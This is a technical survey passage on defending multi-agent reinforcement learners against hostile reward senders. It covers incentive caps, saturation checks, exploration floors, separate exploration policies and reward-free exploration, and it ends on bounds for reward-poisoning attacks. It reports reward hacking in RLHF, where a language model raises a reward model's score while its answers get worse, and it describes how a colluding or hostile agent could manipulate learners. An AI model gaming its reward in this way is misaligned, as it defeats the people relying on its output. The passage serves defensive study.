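Another approach is to count only senders with a good record. In *Reputation-Filtered Reward Reshaping* by Raissouni, Bekhti and colleagues (2025), each agent adds to its own reward the average assessment from the four neighbours with the highest reputation. A neighbour's assessment is its latest prediction error, which measures how far its results exceeded its prediction. Its reputation combines trust, which is a smoothed record of whether agents cooperated, with competence, which is 1 divided by the assessment.

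This formula penalises large assessments, since an assessment of 50 gives a competence of only 0.02. However, neighbours calculate and share their own assessments, and a neighbour that reports 0.001 gets a competence of 1,000. Unless competence carries very little weight, four colluding neighbours could take all four places. A reputation filter therefore needs a limit on reputation scores as well as on payments.

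### Hard and smooth limits

The procedure above uses a hard limit, which leaves payments below the cap unchanged and reduces larger ones to the cap. A smooth limit such as $c \tanh(x/c)$ bends gradually towards the cap instead. With a cap of 2, the two compare as follows:

| Payment | Hard limit | Smooth limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

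The smooth limit still maps incentives of 2 and 4 to different values, but it reduces every honest incentive. An incentive of 1.1 is enough to offset the penalty for pulling the lever, and the smooth limit reduces it to almost exactly the size of that penalty. Raising the cap to compensate would also increase the amount an adversary can add.

Yang and colleagues' incentive networks already limit rewards to 2 smoothly, using an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. A hard cap of 2 is the better choice here because it leaves the rewards that come out of the sigmoid unchanged, whereas a second smooth limit would compress them again.

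The cap's weakness is that it makes all incentives above it equal. In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed this effect of clipping on a reward that agents earn by influencing their teammates. MAGIC uses a learned model to estimate how different the teammates' future would have been if the agent had acted differently. It divides this score by a running standard deviation and clips the result to between 0 and 5. It then multiplies by 0.05 and by a factor between 0 and 1 that is larger when the team is doing better than expected, before adding the task reward. Yu and colleagues prove that clipping never reverses the order of two scores, although it can make two large scores equal. Likewise, if a sender gives an incentive of 5 for clearing waste and 3 for missing it, a recipient with a cap of 2 counts 2 for both and cannot learn the difference.

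*MAGIC* also gives a condition under which the added reward cannot change the best policy. With $N$ agents, a weight of $\lambda$, a limit of $c_{\max}$ and a discount factor of $\gamma$, the condition is

$$\frac{N \lambda c_{\max}}{1-\gamma} < \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the best policy's lead over every other policy in task return. In the paper's simpler tasks, which have five agents and a discount factor of 0.95, the left side is 25. That is a demanding requirement, given that the trained agents averaged only 57.6 per episode on one of these tasks. In the Escape Room, an incentive cannot meet the condition and still work, because it has to outweigh the 1 that an agent saves by standing still.

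### Bounded rewards in language-model training

Single-agent learning has long used limits on rewards. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, clipped rewards. PopArt, introduced in 2016, instead rescaled the learning targets as rewards grew or shrank.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several limits on the score from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A language model trained on this score can learn to raise it while its answers get worse, which is known as reward hacking. The main tests used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, and another language model to judge the answers.

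Simple ceilings helped. Lower ceilings led to lower scores from the reward model but better answers. Fu and colleagues then tried S-shaped curves, and chose one they call Preference as Reward (PAR):

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $r$ is the score of the new answer, and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of an answer from the model before reinforcement learning. The curve is steepest when the two scores are equal, as they nearly are at the start of training, so early improvements have the largest effect on the reward. Centred curves like this one consistently did better than the same curves without subtracting $r_{\text{ref}}$.

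A slow-start variant, $\sigma(3(x-3))$, where $x$ is the centred score, failed. It is about 675 times flatter than PAR at the starting point. The model improved more slowly at first, then the curve rose abruptly and levelled off, and reward hacking followed later in training.

The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, corrected for length, after one pass through the training data. A figure of 50% means no improvement.

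| Treatment of the score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.1% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescale using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The moving clip probably failed because its limits could rise with the scores, leaving no fixed ceiling. Rescaling also uses moving values, but its output stays between 0 and 1. Rescaling did well at first, then declined during a second pass through the data, while PAR held steady. A cap on incentives would have the same weakness as the moving clip if it followed a sender's recent payments, because the sender could raise it by paying more.

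A fixed cap should also help when several agents learn together, and the capping function should still be steep over the range of typical incentives. The rest of the method needs changes. Fu and colleagues had only one reward to cap, but a recipient has to cap the incentives it receives without capping its task reward. Their reference score came from a frozen model, whereas a sender controls the running mean of its own incentives.

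The gains may also be smaller for LIO's Escape Room agents, which have no critic. Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to steadier critics, and the effect was weaker under GRPO, which has no critic either. Under GRPO, Llama 3.1 8B's final win rate was about 62% with PAR and 52% without it. Qwen3-4B did slightly better without PAR, at 84% compared with 81%.

### When every answer earns the same reward

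GRPO also shows what happens to learning when rewards stop varying. For each answer $g$ in a group, it calculates an advantage

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If every answer earns the same reward, both the numerator and the denominator are zero, and standard programs set the advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) contains a short proof that the reward then contributes no gradient at all. The only thing left is the penalty that many programs add to keep the model close to its original version.

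Groups often have no variation in reward. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a standard run on a set of mathematics problems with eight answers per group and found that 58.77% of 16,882 training steps produced such groups. The rate rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late, even as the model improved. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that questions with only correct answers became more common after training and with larger models. More random sampling produced more wrong answers to those questions, which restored some variation. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that in a much larger training project, about 5% of groups still had no variation after several countermeasures.

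Training on such questions changes a model very little. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) selected 190 problems on which a model had succeeded in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. When the researchers trained on these problems, the penalty for drifting from the original model dominated the updates.

In all these cases, the rewards were equal because the questions were too easy or too hard, so the rates do not predict how often a cap would make different incentives equal. But equal rewards affect the update in the same way whatever caused them. LIO's recipients do not subtract a group mean, so equal rewards would make their policies drift, as described earlier, instead of leaving them unchanged.

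Rewards that are nearly equal also slow learning. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a question is close to zero whenever its rewards have a small standard deviation, whatever their average. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily train a model better, because its scores may still vary too little. A smooth cap can cause the same problem. With a cap of 2, it still ranks a payment of 50 above one of 48 in theory, but the difference is far too small to learn from.

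### Four checks for saturation

The variance of incentives, one of the warning signs that Li and colleagues suggest monitoring, cannot detect saturation on its own because it is zero both for a constant payment of 50 and for no payment. The four checks below use quantities that the recipient can record itself. Their alarm levels are starting points for the designer to adjust using a run without an adversary.

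**Payments at the cap.** Over the last $W$ steps, the share of sender $i$'s payments that reach the cap is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{W}\sum_t \mathbf{1}\big[\,|p_{i,t}| \ge c\,\big]$$

where $p_{i,t}$ is the payment before clipping. A share above 50% should trigger an alarm. If it rises for all senders together, the task rewards have probably grown and the cap needs recalculating. If it rises for only one sender, the recipient should ignore that sender's payments until they return to the normal range. A false alarm is likely when an honest sender gives the full cap for cooperation and the recipient has learned to cooperate every time. With LIO senders, the recipient can avoid this by counting only payments strictly above the cap, which their networks cannot produce.

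**Dependence on the recipient's action.** Let $\bar p_i(a)$ be the average payment, after clipping, that follows action $a$ in similar situations. The range of these averages is

$$D_i = \max_a \bar p_i(a) - \min_a \bar p_i(a)$$

If $D_i$ is close to zero but the average payment is not, the sender is paying unconditionally. The recipient loses little by ignoring such payments, since they carry no information about which action to choose. It should also calculate the range before clipping. If the payments differ before clipping but not after, the recipient should check whether the cap is too low for the current task rewards. It should not raise the cap based on the payments alone, because an adversary could send payments of 50 and 60 to make it do so.

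This check needs examples of different actions. Yang and colleagues obtained them in Cleanup by testing incentive functions on three scripted agents: one cleaned successfully, one fired the beam and missed, and one only moved around. The check can raise a false alarm when an honest sender gives the reward late, for example when the door opens instead of when the recipient pulls the lever. It also misses any adversary that rewards the wrong action, because those rewards depend on what the recipient does.

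**The task's share of the variance.** Let $E$ be the recipient's total task reward in an episode and $Z$ its total counted incentive. The task's share is

$$T = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(E)}{\operatorname{Var}(E) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

A low share means incentives account for most of the differences between episodes. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, notes that a reward with high variance can dominate the combined signal even when the other rewards have substantial weight. The formula uses episode totals because a constant reward does not vary from step to step but adds up to more in longer episodes.

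A reasonable alarm level is half the share seen in a clean run. The recipient can then recalculate $T$ without each sender in turn to find the main source of the variance. It should also check the reward that reaches the learner, because the program may be clipping the total if the task reward varies but the final reward does not. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) has a related measure for language models, the share of questions on which rewards vary. A recipient could similarly record the share of situations in which its final reward varies between actions.

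Final rewards can be constant even when the cap is not the cause. If a sender gives exactly 1 for pulling the lever, the recipient ends with 0 whether it pulls or stands still, so it has nothing to learn from. The remedy is a larger incentive. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a related problem in systems that normalise the total reward. When two rewards move in opposite directions, their sum can vary so little that dividing by its standard deviation greatly amplifies the remaining noise.

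**Policy entropy.** Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices in a state:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

With three actions, the entropy of the recipient's policy is 1.10 when all are equally likely and 0.11 when one has a probability of 98% and the others 1% each. The calculation should leave out any exploration floor, which would keep the entropy up even after the learned policy had collapsed. Entropy close to zero while the team is still failing suggests early commitment. In that case, the recipient could return to an earlier saved policy and ignore any sender that has failed another check. The most common false alarm is low entropy in a recipient that has mastered its task and no longer needs to vary its actions. Entropy that stays near its maximum for thousands of episodes suggests that the policy is not learning, and the other checks may show why.

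### A worked example

In the following invented log, a recipient with a cap of 2 plays eight one-step episodes, pulling the lever in three and standing still in five. Sender A gives 2 for pulling the lever, and sender B gives 50 in every episode. The recipient adds the incentive rewards without subtracting running means.

| Action | Episodes | Task reward | From A | From B | Final reward, clipping each payment | Final reward, clipping the total to between -2 and 2 |
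|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 3 | -1 | 2 | 50 | 3 | 2 |
| Stand still | 5 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 2 | 2 |

When the program clips each payment, pulling remains better by 1. When it clips the total, the two actions earn the same.

Suppose the program clips each payment, and the recipient ignores B after these eight episodes. It then learns to pull the lever every time. The checks give these readings for the original eight episodes and for eight later ones:

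| Check | With B | Later, without B |
|---|---|---|
| A's payments at the cap | 37.5% | 100% |
| B's payments at the cap | 100% | Ignored |
| Dependence of A's payments on the action | 2 | Undefined |
| Dependence of B's payments on the action | 0 | Ignored |
| Task's share of the variance | 20% | Undefined |
| Policy entropy (maximum 0.69) | 0.66 | 0 |

In the first eight episodes, the two checks on individual senders clearly identify B. The task's share of 20% is normal for this game, even though it looks low. The task reward varies between -1 and 0 and A's payment between 0 and 2, so the payment has four times the variance.

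The later readings look worse, although the recipient is doing what it should. A program that acted on them automatically might ignore A, the only honest sender, and so remove the recipient's reason to pull the lever. The program should check the team's success rate before responding. It also needs the recipient to stand still occasionally instead of pulling the lever. Doing so in even one of the eight later episodes would show that A still gives a reward of 2 for pulling the lever and nothing otherwise.

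## Keeping exploration independent of received rewards

A recipient that has settled on one action won't test the others unless its program forces it to, and incentives may be the reason it settled. Li and colleagues call for mandatory exploration that does not depend on received incentives, but they don't specify a method. A program could guarantee a minimum rate of random actions, train a second policy just to explore, or finish exploring before it reads any rewards. These methods all keep incentives from influencing which actions the recipient tries, but incentives can still distort what it learns from trying them.

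### What should ignore incentives

Incentives can affect which actions a recipient tries, what it learns from those actions, and its final policy. Only the choice of which actions to try should ignore incentives entirely. The final policy has to respond to them, because an agent in the Escape Room has no other reason to pull the lever. When the recipient learns from the actions it tries, it should count incentives up to the cap, in a form it can correct later.

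Suppose an honest sender A gives a reward of 2 for pulling the lever and a hostile sender B gives a reward of 50 for standing still. Even a recipient that explores as well as it can, by trying both actions equally often, will learn to stand still, and exploring more would only make it more certain that standing still earns the higher reward.

The recipient can guard against this by keeping a separate value estimate, or prediction of future reward, for each source. For a single choice, the estimates would be:

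| Estimate | Pull the lever | Stand still |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | -1 | 0 |
| Incentives from A | 2 | 0 |
| Incentives from B | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 1 | 50 |
| Total with B capped at 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total without B | 1 | 0 |

With only the cap, standing still scores 1 more than the lever. If a check later exposes B, the recipient can drop B's row and immediately prefer the lever. If it had stored only the totals of 1 and 50, it would have to relearn both values.

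In a longer task, the recipient updates the estimate for each source $i$ by

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \beta\,\big[r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\big]$$

where $r_i$ is the reward from that source, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the agent takes there. Adding these updates together gives the ordinary update for the total reward, so separating the sources loses nothing. But every estimate must use the same next action $a'$. At an open door, for example, leaving might earn 10 from the task and standing still might earn 2 from a sender. The best possible total is 10, but adding the best value from each estimate would give 12. The estimates also describe the policy the agent was following, so after dropping a sender it needs some further learning to find the best new policy.

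*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann et al., 2025) used this structure for a different purpose. Its agents have separate outputs for predicting task rewards, novelty rewards and rewards for influencing one another, and the program can set a different discount factor and maximum for each. LIO's recipients in the Escape Room have no value estimates, so they would need a critic for each source. Without these critics, everything they learn goes into a single set of policy parameters, and they cannot remove what they learned from a rejected sender.

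### An exploration floor

The simplest way to protect exploration is to mix the learned policy $\pi$ with random choice. The agent draws its actions from

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Every action then has a probability of at least $\varepsilon/|\mathcal{A}|$, however large the incentives against it.

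Yang and colleagues built this floor into LIO so that agents would try enough actions to discover the effect of incentives. In the Escape Room, they started $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 and lowered it over 1,000 episodes to 0.1 with two agents and 0.3 with three. Each agent has three actions, so the final minimum probability of each action was 3.3% with two agents and 10% with three. The highest final $\varepsilon$ they tried was 0.3.

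The floor also helps honest senders. In Cleanup, where $\varepsilon$ fell to 0.05, a sender's network eventually stopped distinguishing hits from misses. In the Escape Room, where the floors were higher, the incentives stayed correct. Yang and colleagues suggest that a large enough floor keeps them correct because a recipient that might still act uncooperatively gives the sender a reason to keep distinguishing the two. The comparison is only suggestive, since the games also differ in size and learning method.

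An agent can test an incentive for its own action fairly quickly. With an exploration floor of 0.1, a recipient that has learned to stand still pulls the lever about once in 30 steps, or once in six full-length episodes. If a sender is offering a reward of 2 for pulling at that point, the recipient will discover it regardless of what its teammates are doing.

Rediscovering the whole solution takes much longer, because several agents have to deviate at the same step. In ER(2,1), one agent must go to the lever and the other to the door, and either can take either role. If both have learned to stand still, the floors alone produce this at a rate of

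$$2 \times \left(\frac{0.1}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.22\%$$

of steps. In ER(3,2), two agents must pull and one must go to the door, which gives three possible arrangements. With a floor of 0.3, the rate is $3 \times 0.1^3 = 0.3\%$. Yang and colleagues' higher floor for three agents thus roughly offsets the difficulty of adding one. Keeping it at 0.1 would have reduced the rate to 0.011%.

More generally, when all $N$ agents are needed and each has three actions, the rate is $N(\varepsilon/3)^N$. The table shows how long a team that has given up would wait on average, and how often a trained team would carry out its plan in spite of the random actions:

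| Game | Steps until the needed joint action, ε = 0.1 | Steps until the needed joint action, ε = 0.3 | Trained team all act as intended, ε = 0.1 | Trained team all act as intended, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER(2,1) | 450 | 50 | 87% | 64% |
| ER(3,2) | 9,000 | 333 | 81% | 51% |
| ER(4,3) | 202,500 | 2,500 | 76% | 41% |
| ER(5,4) | 4.9 million | 20,000 | 71% | 33% |

With an exploration floor of 0.1, each extra agent multiplies the wait by 20 or more. Raising the floor to 0.3 shortens the wait, but a trained team of five carries out its plan on only a third of steps. A designer can turn the floor off once training is over, but robots that continue learning in use have to keep it and will make mistakes as a result.

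The recipients in the *PIMbot* attack may already have had an exploration floor, because Nikkhoo and colleagues used LIO's hyperparameters, but neither *PIMbot* paper mentions one. At 0.1, exploration from the floors alone would have solved ER(2,1) in about 1.1% of five-step episodes, which would be hard to distinguish from zero on a graph of success rates. If the floor was in place, the robots kept trying actions after the first 1,800 episodes but learned nothing useful from doing so.

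The update has to use the probabilities that the agent sampled from. This correction is small, because the ratio of the learned probability to the sampled one never exceeds $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, or 1.11 for a floor of 0.1. The random part should cover only actions that are safe to try. Li and colleagues want rule-based supervisors to restrict what robots can do near people, and the floor should spread its probability over the actions that such a supervisor allows.

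### Entropy bonuses depend on rewards

Many programs encourage exploration differently, by adding a bonus for policy entropy to the learning objective. This looks like a floor, but a large enough incentive can overwhelm it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, show that agents with such a bonus settle on probabilities of

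$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the weight of the bonus. Adding the same amount to every value changes nothing, so for a single choice an unconditional payment leaves exploration intact. A conditional one can eliminate it. In the example with senders A and B, pulling is worth 1 and standing still is worth 50. With a weight of 1, the recipient would pull the lever with a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-22}$. Capping B at 2 raises that to 27%, so an entropy bonus becomes useful only once a cap is in place. A floor of 0.1 would guarantee 5% with no cap at all.

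LIO uses both a floor and an entropy bonus. In the Escape Room, the bonus has a weight of only 0.01, so even a difference of 1 in value would make the worse action extremely rare. Nearly all of the lasting exploration must therefore come from the floor.

Another benefit of entropy bonuses is that agents gradually forget old preferences. Geng and colleagues measure a preference by the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities. Without the bonus, this number accumulates every past difference in value, so the effects of a long period of bad incentives take a long time to reverse. With the bonus, the effect of past differences fades exponentially, and a preference lasts only while the preferred action continues to earn more. That would help a recipient recover after a hostile sender stops sending incentives.

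Geng and colleagues also examined how much exploration helps cooperation. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, any defection ruins the environment, and neither player earns anything until it recovers, which takes 20 steps on average. Players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation, but can also get stuck defecting. With a discount factor of 0.9, about half of all starting policies led to cooperation at an entropy weight of 0.5, and all of them did at 1.5. At weights of 3 and 5.5, exploration also weakened the preference for cooperating.

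The equations behind these results assume that agents estimate the value of every action accurately, so they leave out the difficulty of finding a good action. The results also depend on the threat of a ruined environment. As Geng and colleagues point out, exploration only keeps cooperative actions available, and something else has to make cooperation rewarding.

### A separate exploration policy

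An agent that acts at random rarely finds a long sequence of correct actions. In DeepSea, a standard test, an agent crosses a grid one row at a time, moving left or right at each step, and reaches the reward only if it goes right every time. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 1,000 episodes on a grid of 10 rows, and about once in a million on a grid of 20.

One solution is to reward novelty. A count-based bonus gives a reward of $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$ for reaching a state the agent has visited $N(s)$ times, so it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, trained A2C, an actor-critic method, on DeepSea. Without a bonus, A2C did well at 10 rows but learned nothing at 14. Adding a bonus raised its average return over training at 14 rows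 to 0.94, out of a possible 0.99.

A novelty bonus is an added reward and can distort the policy like any other. Schäfer and colleagues therefore train two policies. An exploration policy collects all the data and learns from the task reward plus the novelty bonus. An exploitation policy learns from the same data using only the task reward.

An agent that receives incentives could adapt the approach of Schäfer and colleagues by leaving incentives out of the exploration policy's reward and adding capped incentives to the exploitation policy's reward. Incentives would then influence the agent's final policy but not what it tries while exploring. Schäfer and colleagues studied single agents, so this use is untested.

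Their results show when separation is worthwhile. They tested on DeepSea and a new task called Hallway, in which an agent must walk to a goal and stay there, even though a novelty bonus rewards it for leaving. The table gives average returns over training for A2C with a count-based bonus, across five runs. The first Hallway number is the distance to the goal, and the second is the number of empty cells beyond it.

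| Task | One policy | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 14 rows | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| DeepSea, 20 rows | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Hallway, 20 and 0 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Hallway, 20 and 20 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Hallway, 30 and 0 | -0.33 | 0.55 |
| Hallway, 30 and 30 | -0.06 | 0.22 |

Separation did worse in DeepSea, where seeking novelty leads towards the reward, but helped in three of these four Hallway tasks, where novelty and reward lead the agent in different directions. Results also varied a lot between runs. However, separation made performance less sensitive to the weight of the novelty bonus. In the 10-row DeepSea, the A2C version came close to the best return for almost every weight between 0.01 and 100.

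The main weakness is that the exploitation policy learns from actions that another policy chose. To correct for this, the program weights each update by the exploitation policy's probability of taking the action divided by the exploration policy's. If the exploitation policy would pull the lever 90% of the time and the exploration policy does so 1% of the time, the update from a single pull gets a weight of 90. Schäfer and colleagues found that these weights became unstable and that some drops in performance coincided with the instability. A floor on the exploration policy's action probabilities would help here too. With a total floor of 0.1 split equally among three actions, no weight could exceed 30.

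Training the exploration policy on novelty alone makes it more independent of received rewards. In the 10-row DeepSea, the exploitation policy still learned the task, even though the exploration policy never earned high returns. In the harder Hallway task, the two policies diverged more and learning appeared to suffer. A penalty for the distance between the policies kept them closer and made returns steadier.

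With incentives, that penalty should apply only to the exploitation policy. The exploitation policy has learned from incentives, so pulling the exploration policy towards it would let incentives influence what the agent tries.

A LIO sender creates another difficulty because it learns from how the recipient responds to incentives. If the recipient always acted on its exploration policy, it would not respond to the sender's incentives, and the sender's cost term would push them towards zero. The recipient should therefore use its exploration policy in only some episodes, perhaps one in ten, and its exploitation policy in the rest.

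### How other agents can manufacture novelty

An exploration policy that ignores incentives can still be distracted. Some novelty bonuses reward the agent for failing to predict what happens next. These bonuses normally shrink as the agent learns, but they never disappear when what happens next is random. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem because an agent with such a bonus could watch a screen of static forever.

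A hostile teammate can have the same effect as the television. Suppose it chooses between two positions, coded 0 and 1, by tossing a fair coin at each step. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the recipient watches. If the exploration policy receives this error as a bonus, it can keep collecting the bonus by staying where it can see the teammate, even though the teammate has given the recipient no incentive reward.

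The usual remedies work less well when the distraction is a teammate rather than a screen showing static. The intrinsic curiosity module learns to describe a state by the features that reveal which action the agent has just taken. These features exclude static, because the agent has no effect on it, but they can include the behaviour of a teammate that reacts to the agent's moves. Random network distillation trains one network to imitate a second network with fixed random parameters, and gives the agent a bonus based on the imitation error for each observation. The bonus fades as an observation is repeated, but a teammate could sustain it by continuing to produce new observations.

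Counting visits is safer in a small game. Three agents in the Escape Room have only 27 combinations of positions, so an adversary soon runs out of new ones to show the recipient. The recipient could also count only its own positions, which no other agent can change directly, but it would then get no bonus for reaching the new team arrangements it needs to find, such as two agents at the lever and one at the door.

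Using separate exploration and exploitation policies limits the harm an adversary can do by distracting the recipient with novelty. The exploitation policy receives no reward for novelty, so a distraction can waste data without directly teaching the recipient to prefer it. If the exploration policy runs in one episode in ten, an adversary can waste at most a tenth of the episodes this way.

### Paying peers to explore

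Other researchers have made exploration depend on rewards between agents deliberately. In *PIMAEX*, Kölle and colleagues reward agents for leading one another to new states. At each step every agent sends a short message, and agent $j$ earns

$$\sum_{k \neq j}\big[w_1 P_{jk} + w_2 P_{jk}\, r_k + w_3 V_{jk}\big]$$

where $P_{jk}$ measures how much $j$'s message changed what agent $k$ did, $r_k$ is the novelty bonus that $k$ then earned, and $V_{jk}$ is the change in the novelty that $k$ expects to find later. To measure influence, the program compares $k$'s behaviour with what it would have been, on average, if $j$ had sent some other message.

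The test game had four agents. Each could consume an item for a reward of 1 or explore for no reward. Every 2,000 successful explore actions raised production for everyone, and success was certain only when at least two agents explored together. Kölle and colleagues trained each version with only one of the terms, using three random seeds. Agents in all of these versions earned more reward than agents with a novelty bonus alone, which earned more than agents with no bonus.

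The version that shared peers' novelty bonuses had the highest return, but it did not explore the most. Two of its agents did most of the exploring while the other two mainly consumed. The agents that explored most within an episode were rewarded for influence and their own novelty, but not for their peers' novelty. Kölle and colleagues conclude that rewarding agents for others' novelty does not necessarily increase exploration. The versions also differed in how they measured influence and in one training weight, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing.

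Used as a safeguard, this scheme would make manipulation easier. If agents reported their own novelty bonuses, a hostile agent could report a huge bonus and so reward its teammates for sending whatever messages it wanted. The design would limit the harm because the influence reward trains only the part of each agent that chooses messages, while the part that chooses actions learns from the task reward and the agent's own novelty bonus. A false report would therefore corrupt the agents' messages before it affected their actions.

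### Exploring before any reward is known

The strongest form of independence is to explore with no rewards at all. Chi Jin and colleagues introduced this setting, called *reward-free exploration*, in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In the exploration phase, the agent acts and records which states follow from which actions, without seeing any reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from its records, without further access to the environment.

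Since the agent might later be given any reward function, it has to try every action often enough in every state it can reach with reasonable probability. Jin and colleagues' algorithm first learns how to reach each state, then uses what it has learned to collect data.

This benefits the recipient because no incentive can influence the data, and the data remain useful when the incentives change. If a sender turns out to be hostile, the recipient can remove that sender's incentives and plan again from the same data. The planning phase still needs caps on incentives, because planning with a corrupted reward produces a corrupted policy.

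The price is more exploration. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an algorithm for a single agent that needs on the order of

$$\frac{S^2 A}{\delta^2}$$

episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $\delta$ the permitted error as a fraction of the total reward. The best methods that see rewards while exploring need a number proportional to $S$ instead of $S^2$. They can concentrate on the states that matter for one goal, while reward-free exploration has to prepare for all of them.

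*A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to Markov games, in which several players act at once. The table compares bounds on the number of episodes for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players have $A$ and $B$ actions, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\delta$ is now the permitted error in total reward. The bounds again omit logarithmic factors, except those that depend on the number of games, $K$.

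| Method | Sees rewards while exploring? | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-VI | Yes | $H^3 S A B/\delta^2$ |
| Nash V-learning | Yes | $H^6 S (A+B)/\delta^2$ |
| VI-Zero | No | $H^4 S A B \log K/\delta^2$ |

VI-Zero sets all rewards to zero while exploring, then solves $K$ games that share the same environment but have different rewards. It needs $H \log K$ times as many episodes as Nash-VI, a modest increase for a five-step game with a few possible sets of incentives.

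The number of joint actions is a bigger obstacle. A reward function might depend on any combination of actions, so the players have to try every combination. With 20 actions each, that means 400 combinations, whereas the bound for Nash V-learning grows only with the sum, 40. For more than two players with arbitrary rewards, Liu and colleagues prove a bound of

$$\frac{H^4 S^2 \prod_i A_i}{\delta^2}$$

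in which the players' numbers of actions multiply. In the Escape Room, each new agent triples the number of joint actions and also triples the number of possible positions, so the bound grows 27-fold. Two agents have 81 combinations of positions and joint actions to try, and five have 59,049. Liu and colleagues reach the same bound with a method that sees rewards, so for larger teams the expense comes mainly from the number of players.

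The guarantees also assume that every player follows the exploration algorithm. If a hostile robot never goes to the lever, the joint actions in which it pulls the lever are never tested. And honest LIO senders would have to stop learning during the exploration phase, or their cost term could reduce their incentives to zero before any recipient was ready to respond.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Where it fits | Main drawback |
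|---|---|---|
| Exploration floor | Small teams, and tasks where a single action earns an incentive | Random mistakes by trained agents, and very long waits for joint actions in larger teams |
| Separate exploration policy | Tasks that need long sequences of actions before any reward | Unstable learning from another policy's data, and distraction by manufactured novelty |
| Reward-free exploration | Small games or simulators in which every player follows the procedure | The number of joint actions |

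An exploration floor is a good default because it takes a one-line change and no reward can remove it. The floor should stay above zero while the agent is learning. Any of the three methods should be combined with separate value estimates, so that the recipient can correct what it has learned when it stops trusting a sender. A separate exploration policy is worth adding when random actions almost never reach the reward, and it should have its own floor.

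Nikkhoo and colleagues caution that independent exploration may not help where there is no optimal solution. This caveat, which the 2026 paper omits, applies to all three methods. Nikkhoo and colleagues do not define "no optimal solution", but two of their games suggest what it could cover. In ER(4,3), if an adversary refuses to move, the other three robots cannot do the work of four, whatever they try. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploration confirms that defecting earns 1 more than cooperating. An entropy bonus could raise the cooperation rate towards 50%, but not past it unless incentives or some other mechanism made cooperating worthwhile.

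For problems like these, Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest redesigning the task to rely on fewer robots. In ER(4,2), three robots can still escape if the fourth does not move. Redundancy also makes exploration more productive. If four robots have learned to stand still and each has a floor of 0.1, they find a successful joint action about 86 times as often in ER(4,2) as in ER(4,3).

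## What a manipulator can still do within the limits

A cap and an episode budget limit how much reward a hostile sender can add, but the sender still chooses which actions to reward. Researchers call this kind of influence reward poisoning. An attacker changes a learner's rewards, within some limit, so that the learner adopts a policy the attacker has chosen. If a recipient caps incentives at $c$, a hostile sender is an attacker that can change each reward by at most $c$.

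Unlike a poisoned learner, which sees only the altered total reward and doesn't know that anyone has altered it, a recipient sees its task reward separately and knows who sent each incentive. It can therefore identify a suspicious sender and discard what it learned from that sender. But a recipient can't protect itself by ignoring every incentive, as a poisoned learner would ideally ignore every change to its reward, because it needs some senders to influence what it does.

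### Safe and feasible attack sizes

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers that can raise or lower each reward by at most $c$. The victim uses Q-learning and takes some random actions. Adding $c$ at every step raises an action's value by $c/(1-\gamma)$, and subtracting it lowers the value by the same amount, so an attacker can close a gap between two actions of at most $2c/(1-\gamma)$. If $g$ is the smallest gap in any state between the best action and the next best, the learner eventually finds the right policy whenever

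$$c < \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\, g$$

Below this size, the learned policy is certified safe. If $g^\dagger$ is the largest gap the attacker has to reverse, a successful attack exists whenever

$$c > \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\, g^\dagger$$

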